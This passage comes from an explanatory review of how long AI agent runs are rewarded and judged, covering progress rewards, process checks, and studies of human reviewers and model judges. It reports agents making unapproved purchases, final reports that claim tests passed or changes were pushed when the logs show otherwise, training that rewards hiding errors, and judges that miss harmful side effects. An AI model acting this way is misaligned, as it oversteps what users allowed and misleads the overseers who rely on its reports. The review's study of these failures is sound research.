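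Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a worse policy look best in some task unless the developer can assume more about the task. The change in promise that Jia and colleagues recommend as a reward has the safe form, a difference between two potentials, with the chance of success as the potential. OpenClaw-RL's votes generally don't have this form because they score an action and its immediate result.

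ProCredit deliberately departs from the theorem by not setting the final potential to zero, because a zero final potential would again give all failed runs the same total score. Ma and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if some policy can always complete the task. Otherwise, the agent may learn to settle for partial work. Suppose one plan always passes nine of ten checks but never completes the task, earning 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Another completes the task a quarter of the time and passes no checks otherwise, earning 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 on average. Training would favor the first plan, even though it never completes the task.

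### From preferences between runs to step scores

These methods need a final score, but sometimes the only evidence is that one run was better than another. Liu and colleagues turn such preferences into step rewards. They train a language model to make the actions in preferred runs more likely and those in rejected runs less likely. The reward for an action is

0.05 × ln(its probability under this model / its probability under the agent's previous version)

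If the new model gives an action a probability of 40% and the old agent gave it 20%, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. An action that has become less likely gets a negative reward. Training combines these rewards with the result of the whole run.

On a simulated shopping site, this method succeeded in 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77% to 80% for methods that used only final results. In Sokoban, it solved 91.7% of puzzles, compared with 86.3% for the best of those methods. Liu and colleagues also tested it on role-played social situations. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the agent's score for achieving its goal rose from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10, though GPT-4o was also the judge.

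Liu and colleagues prove that if the model fits the preferences perfectly, the step rewards in a run add up to the run's underlying value plus a constant. They describe this as a form of potential-based shaping. But as with Jia and colleagues' method, the total doesn't show which step was at fault, so the model has to learn that from other runs that combine the steps differently.

### The same answer from different conduct

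Two runs can reach the same result in very different ways. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check parts of an agent's work separately from its answer. In one example, the agent has to name a 2014 animated film with a song by the singer Leah McFall. The agent searches for evidence, quotes a sentence from a source and answers *The Book of Life*. A program checks that the sentence appears in the source and that the evidence matches the agent's search or answer.

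The total reward for a run is

w × score for the answer + (1 − w) × score for the checks

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The table compares that run with two invented ones, using a weight of 0.5.

| Run | Answer | Checks | Reward for the answer only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes real evidence | Right | All pass | 1 | 1 |
| Makes up its quotations | Right | All fail | 1 | 0.5 |
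| Quotes real evidence but picks the wrong film | Wrong | All pass | 0 | 0.5 |

A reward based only on the answer gives the same score to the honest run and the one with made-up quotations. The combined reward gives them different scores, but it scores the run with made-up quotations the same as an honest mistake. A developer has to decide how much weight to give conduct relative to results, and the checks can't determine that. For most of training, Xu and colleagues draw the weight at random for each question instead of fixing it.

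On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, adding the checks raised a small model's accuracy from 57.7% to 60.2%. Using a model judge to score the steps instead gave 58.3%. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the agent only for finding the right evidence, not for its answer, it reached 47.3%, barely better than the 46.8% it scored without training. These results support adding such checks to a score for the answer, but not replacing that score with them. They are weak evidence about very long tasks, because the agents took at most three to five steps.

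A passing check shows only that the thing it tests is correct. In one mathematics example, the program confirms that 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178 but doesn't check whether that was the right calculation.

### Progress toward a goal and approval of conduct

Most of these signals measure progress toward a goal that someone has already specified, so they can conflict with how a person would judge the agent's conduct. Suppose the checks for the conference trip require a flight that arrives on time, a hotel near the venue and a total within budget. At step eight, the agent buys the non-refundable ticket without asking. The flight check now passes, so ProCredit rewards the step the traveler would object to most.

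Adding a check for unapproved purchases would be of limited help. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues count toward progress only the checks that fail before the agent starts, so that progress begins at zero. A rule against unapproved purchases is satisfied at the start, so it would not count. If the final test includes the rule, the run fails, but the progress score still doesn't single out step eight. Many of the things people care about in an agent's conduct are prohibitions like this, which a developer would have to track separately.

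Potential-based shaping can't correct the omission either, because it preserves the policy that is best under the original reward. If that reward doesn't account for unapproved purchases, the best policy won't either. The checks may also measure the result poorly. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, reflect weak tests or leaked answers instead of real repairs.

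OpenClaw-RL comes closer to using human judgment when the agent works for a person, because the next event it learns from may be that person's reply. But the reply is only one person's immediate reaction. In one experiment, a language model played a student who used the agent for homework and didn't want the answers to look AI-written. After about a dozen sessions, the agent learned to write answers that the student would approve of, though a teacher might not.

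Liu and colleagues' method could learn from people's preferences between whole runs, although in their experiments a program or a language model supplied the preferences. It would then look for the steps that distinguish the runs people liked. If people preferred the conference trip for its polished report and overlooked the ticket, the method could correctly trace their approval to the report in step twenty and train the agent to write more like it.

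## How well people and models judge long agent runs

A labeler who sees the whole run of the conference trip, rather than a snapshot, can find the ticket that the agent bought without asking, but still has to spend time looking for it and recognize that it matters. Several recent studies measured how often people and language models catch such problems.

### People checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its actions with descriptions, summaries and screenshots.

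In the opening study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in to correct it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got to the right answer.

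Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the agent's log only if the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Participants also found the logs long and repetitive.

The researchers then tested three ways to summarize a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could still read the full log.

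| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can still carry out a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution.

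People also disagreed about what counted as correct. The aquarium's ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. One person who received five of six recipes called the result "probably good enough". Others changed their request after seeing partial results, much like the criteria drift that Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira observed. So a label of "correct" on a long run may depend on who gives it and when.

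### Faster checking, but more confidence in mistakes

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log. Clicking on a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

The last column of the table gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

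| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

These estimates are very uncertain because the study was so small. Only the last effect's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88).

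People found errors faster with the new display, but the reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because people rejected two of them with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

The checklist may have misled people. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark. They suspect the check marks made people too confident. Many labeling schemes ask people how strongly they prefer one output over another, so a display like this could make the mistaken labels look like the most reliable ones.

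Better displays can help with some kinds of error. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered questions that tested whether they understood a run and could locate errors. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with ordinary logs, taking an average of 44 seconds with the diagram and 100 with the logs.

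The two results are compatible. A red mark makes a failed command easy to find, but when an agent guesses the price of a youth ticket, no single action fails, so someone has to notice the guess and ask whether it was acceptable.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people read only an agent's final report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with the recorded actions in a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action from the report alone, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

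A useful report has to leave out most of the log, so these figures don't show that the reports were bad. Claims not supported by any action are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push command.

The researchers checked 99 of the agents' claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. That share doesn't give an overall error rate, because they drew the sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They had planned to use a language model for this check, but it accepted too many claims, 66 of the same 99, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true.

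Omissions in a report were also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports on sessions where this happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports on other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the original plan instead of what the agent did. They sorted planned, executed and reported steps into types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

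repair score = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

A reported step fits the plan or the log if it appears there in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits the file. The agent then reports the edit and the tests. Both reported steps fit the plan (a share of 1) and only the edit fits the log (a share of 0.5), so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

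The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally match the plan better than the log. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this increase follows from the formula. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the score can't be positive. Larger departures allow higher scores. The examples of unsupported claims are therefore more convincing evidence than the correlation.

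### Training on a partial view

Leon Lang and colleagues analyzed in 2024 what happens when developers train an agent on the judgments of someone who sees only part of each run. In their model, the evaluator forms beliefs about the hidden part and judges the run accordingly:

estimated value = average of G(s), with s drawn from the evaluator's beliefs after seeing o

Here G(s) is the true value of a complete run s, and o is the part the evaluator sees. The formula resembles the foresight value in Liang and colleagues' shopping study, but here the evaluator is missing information about what the agent did, rather than about what will happen later.

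Training on these judgments favors the agent with the highest estimated value. This agent may be worse than the best possible one. Lang and colleagues prove that if so, it must lead the evaluator to overestimate its work more than the best agent would ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real value to correct an underestimate ("overjustification"), or both.

In an invented example, an agent can install a program. The installation is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it breaks something. A risky installation works 40% of the time, while a reliable one always works. If the log contains no error messages and few details, the evaluator is 80% sure that the installation worked. A detailed log removes all doubt but wastes some of the user's time, which lowers the value by 0.2.

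| Installation | Agent's behavior | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Don't install | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | Install and hide any errors | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reliable | Install and keep a short log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reliable | Install and keep a detailed log | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training favors hiding errors in the risky case and writing a needlessly detailed log in the reliable one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raises the estimate.

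A developer who knows what the evaluator saw and believed can sometimes correct for the information the evaluator lacked. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases, several different goals fit the same judgments equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

In this model, showing the evaluator everything would solve the problem. In practice, people can have the whole log and still miss what is in it, as Magentic-UI's users did. An error on a screenshot that nobody opens affects the label much as one that the developer never displayed would.

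### Early tests of model judges

A language model can quickly read a log that would take a person an hour, so developers increasingly use models as judges. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges on 1,302 runs by web agents. Six experts labeled the runs. When two experts labeled the same run, they agreed 89% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

No model judge had a precision above 70%, which means that at least three in ten of the runs each judge approved had actually failed. This is a serious problem for a developer who uses the approved runs as training examples.

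Giving a judge more information didn't always help. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it received the agent's actions and reasoning but not the final page. Adding a screenshot of that page raised precision to 64.5%, but adding the page's text as well lowered it to 62.1%. GPT-4o mini is now old, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

### Longer text and more turns

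Wang and colleagues' Plan-RewardBench, a test set of 1,171 pairs of agent runs, is harder for judges because many of the worse runs closely resemble the better ones. Model judges labeled the pairs, and people checked a sample. In the team's July 2026 results, the best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% across seven groups of tasks, where guessing would give 50%. No judge reached 70% on the hardest planning tasks with several user requests.

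Accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded about 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that read two runs together declined most, possibly because their input is twice as long. But the drop probably depends on a small sample, because the longest single run in the set has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are much shorter, so few pairs can exceed 32,000.

The pattern looks different when Wang and colleagues group the pairs by number of turns. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

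| Turns | Model judges | Reward models that score each run separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Model judges and reward models both did best on runs of 16 to 20 turns. On the longest runs, the model judges still did better than on the shortest, while the reward models were barely better than guessing. The kinds of task also differ between the length groups, and short runs often test whether an agent should use a tool at all. So the table doesn't isolate the effect of length or show that judges generally get worse with every extra turn.

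When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often favored the agent that completed the original plan. Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls, and they gave agents credit for retrying a failed action even when the agent repeated exactly the same call. An agent trained on these judgments could learn to take extra actions that don't help complete the task.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a separate benchmark and asked a judge to pick one. Choosing at random gave a score of 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.1, about half of the possible improvement. However, using a judge to rank finished attempts is easier than using one for training.

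### Good work for a different request

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, designed a test around runs that look complete but don't do what the user asked. They built it in three steps:

1. Annotators wrote two similar instructions that differed in an important requirement.
2. They recorded themselves carrying out each instruction on a computer.
3. The researchers paired each recording with its own instruction and with the other one.

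A judge should mark a recording as a success when it is paired with its own instruction and as a failure when it is paired with the other, slightly different one. Every failure in the test is therefore competent work for a different request, so the judge can't spot it by looking for clumsy work and has to check the details against the instruction.

In one item, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent. The recording has 115 steps in two graphics programs. The person draws a pentagon instead of a triangle, then recolors and exports the logo correctly.

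The finished test has 1,373 items with a median length of 121 steps. People also found the recordings hard to check. The researchers discarded 327 of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions because reviewers couldn't resolve doubts about whether they met every requirement. The first round of review took an average of 1.7 hours per recording.

The researchers tested 11 models. Some received every action and a smaller mcopy of every screenshot at once. Others used tools to search the log and open selected screenshots. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successful runs accepted and the share of failed runs rejected. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

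The table gives results for 528 hard items, which three other models had often misjudged, and balanced accuracy on 683 easier ones.

| Judge | Access to the run | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard items | Balanced accuracy, easier items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
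| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the best current judges may do better.

The results strongly support showing a judge more than the end of a run. One judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots, it reached only 57.7%.

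But access to everything in a run wasn't enough to judge it well. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could choose what to inspect, though it opened an average of only about 12 screenshots per run. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, falling from 77.6% to 70.4%. The two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing screenshots caused these changes.

Judges had particular trouble with harmful side effects, where a run achieves the goal but also does something unrequested that causes harm or creates a risk. A judge got credit only if it rejected the run and named the right kind of mistake. By this measure, GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 24% of side effects, compared with 78% of failures to achieve the main goal and 73% of misunderstandings. Every other tool-using judge in the main comparison scored below 13% on side effects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7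 approved a run that completed the requested work but also posted an update to a channel for the entire staff. The non-refundable conference ticket is a similar mistake.

Judges with similar scores can affect training very differently. Suppose a developer uses GPT-5.5 with tools to select successful runs, and it has the same error rates as on the hard items. If only 100 of 1,000 runs succeed, it will approve about 72 of the successes and about 90 of the 900 failures. More than half of the selected runs would be failures, even though the judge rejects 90% of failures.

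This calculation may not match a real project, because people made all the recordings and every failure is a near miss. Real agents also crash, get stuck in loops and gradually lose track of the task. Some of those failures are probably easier to recognize.

### When two runs get the same score

Even a judge that is always right about success leaves many comparisons undecided. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) compared agents on five groups of benchmarks and found that two agents had the same success score on 74.9% of tasks. Giving partial credit for unfinished work reduced ties to 49.7%, and looking at how soon each agent made progress reduced them to about 35%.

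Suppose two runs reach these stages of a task:

| Progress | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| 50% | Step 4 | Step 6 |
| 75% | Step 9 | Step 8 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

Both runs fail, and both deserve 75% partial credit. One of Diaz's rules, return-paired preference, awards each stage to the run that reaches it sooner:

preference for A = share of progress A reaches sooner − share B reaches sooner

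Run A wins the first two quarters and run B wins the third, so the preference for A is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Another rule, lexicographic return, compares the runs only at the highest stage where they differ. It also breaks the tie, but in favor of run B, which reached 75% sooner.

The extra distinctions seem to reflect real differences between agents. The agents in 78% of pairs had statistically significant differences in return-paired preference, compared with 58% for success scores. When Diaz compared runs from the same model as if they came from different models, neither measure showed a false difference.

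However, the preferences in this study came from a formula based on the assumption that faster progress is better, not from people. Diaz acknowledges that speed isn't always desirable and that the method works only if the stages represent real progress. Diaz also tested the rules on simulated agents with a known ranking, and the rules recovered that ranking well. But the worse agents were copies of an ideal agent with random errors added, so slower progress usually did mean worse decisions.

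Both of Diaz's rules, like ProCredit's progress rewards, could favor an agent that buys the conference ticket without asking. People tend to neglect duration when they judge a whole experience, but these rules can rank one agent above another because it was faster. A ranking with fewer ties makes it easier to tell agents apart, but it may not match what people want.

### Passing the tests and passing review

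Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking results with a program, but such checks also pass some failed runs and reject some successful ones. In the 2025 study of web agents by Lù and colleagues, rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than that of any model judge, but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. An agent could complete a task in a valid way that the rules didn't cover.

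Automatic tests can overrate the code that agents write. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source software projects and compared the results of automatic tests with human review. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready for a project to accept. The code often did what the task required but had poor quality, incomplete tests or missing documentation. METR estimated that fixing each solution that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average.

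METR followed this with a larger study in 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software repair benchmark. Allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of producing acceptable code.

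A maintainer may reject working code because someone will have to read it, change it and fix whatever it breaks, perhaps years later. Tests usually check whether the code works now, so training an agent only to pass them gives it little incentive to make that later work easier.

Maintainers' reviews are still forecasts, because maintainers judge a change before anyone has had to work with it. METR didn't follow the accepted and rejected solutions to see which caused problems later. The comparison shows that experienced people look for problems that the tests miss, but not how accurately they predict them.
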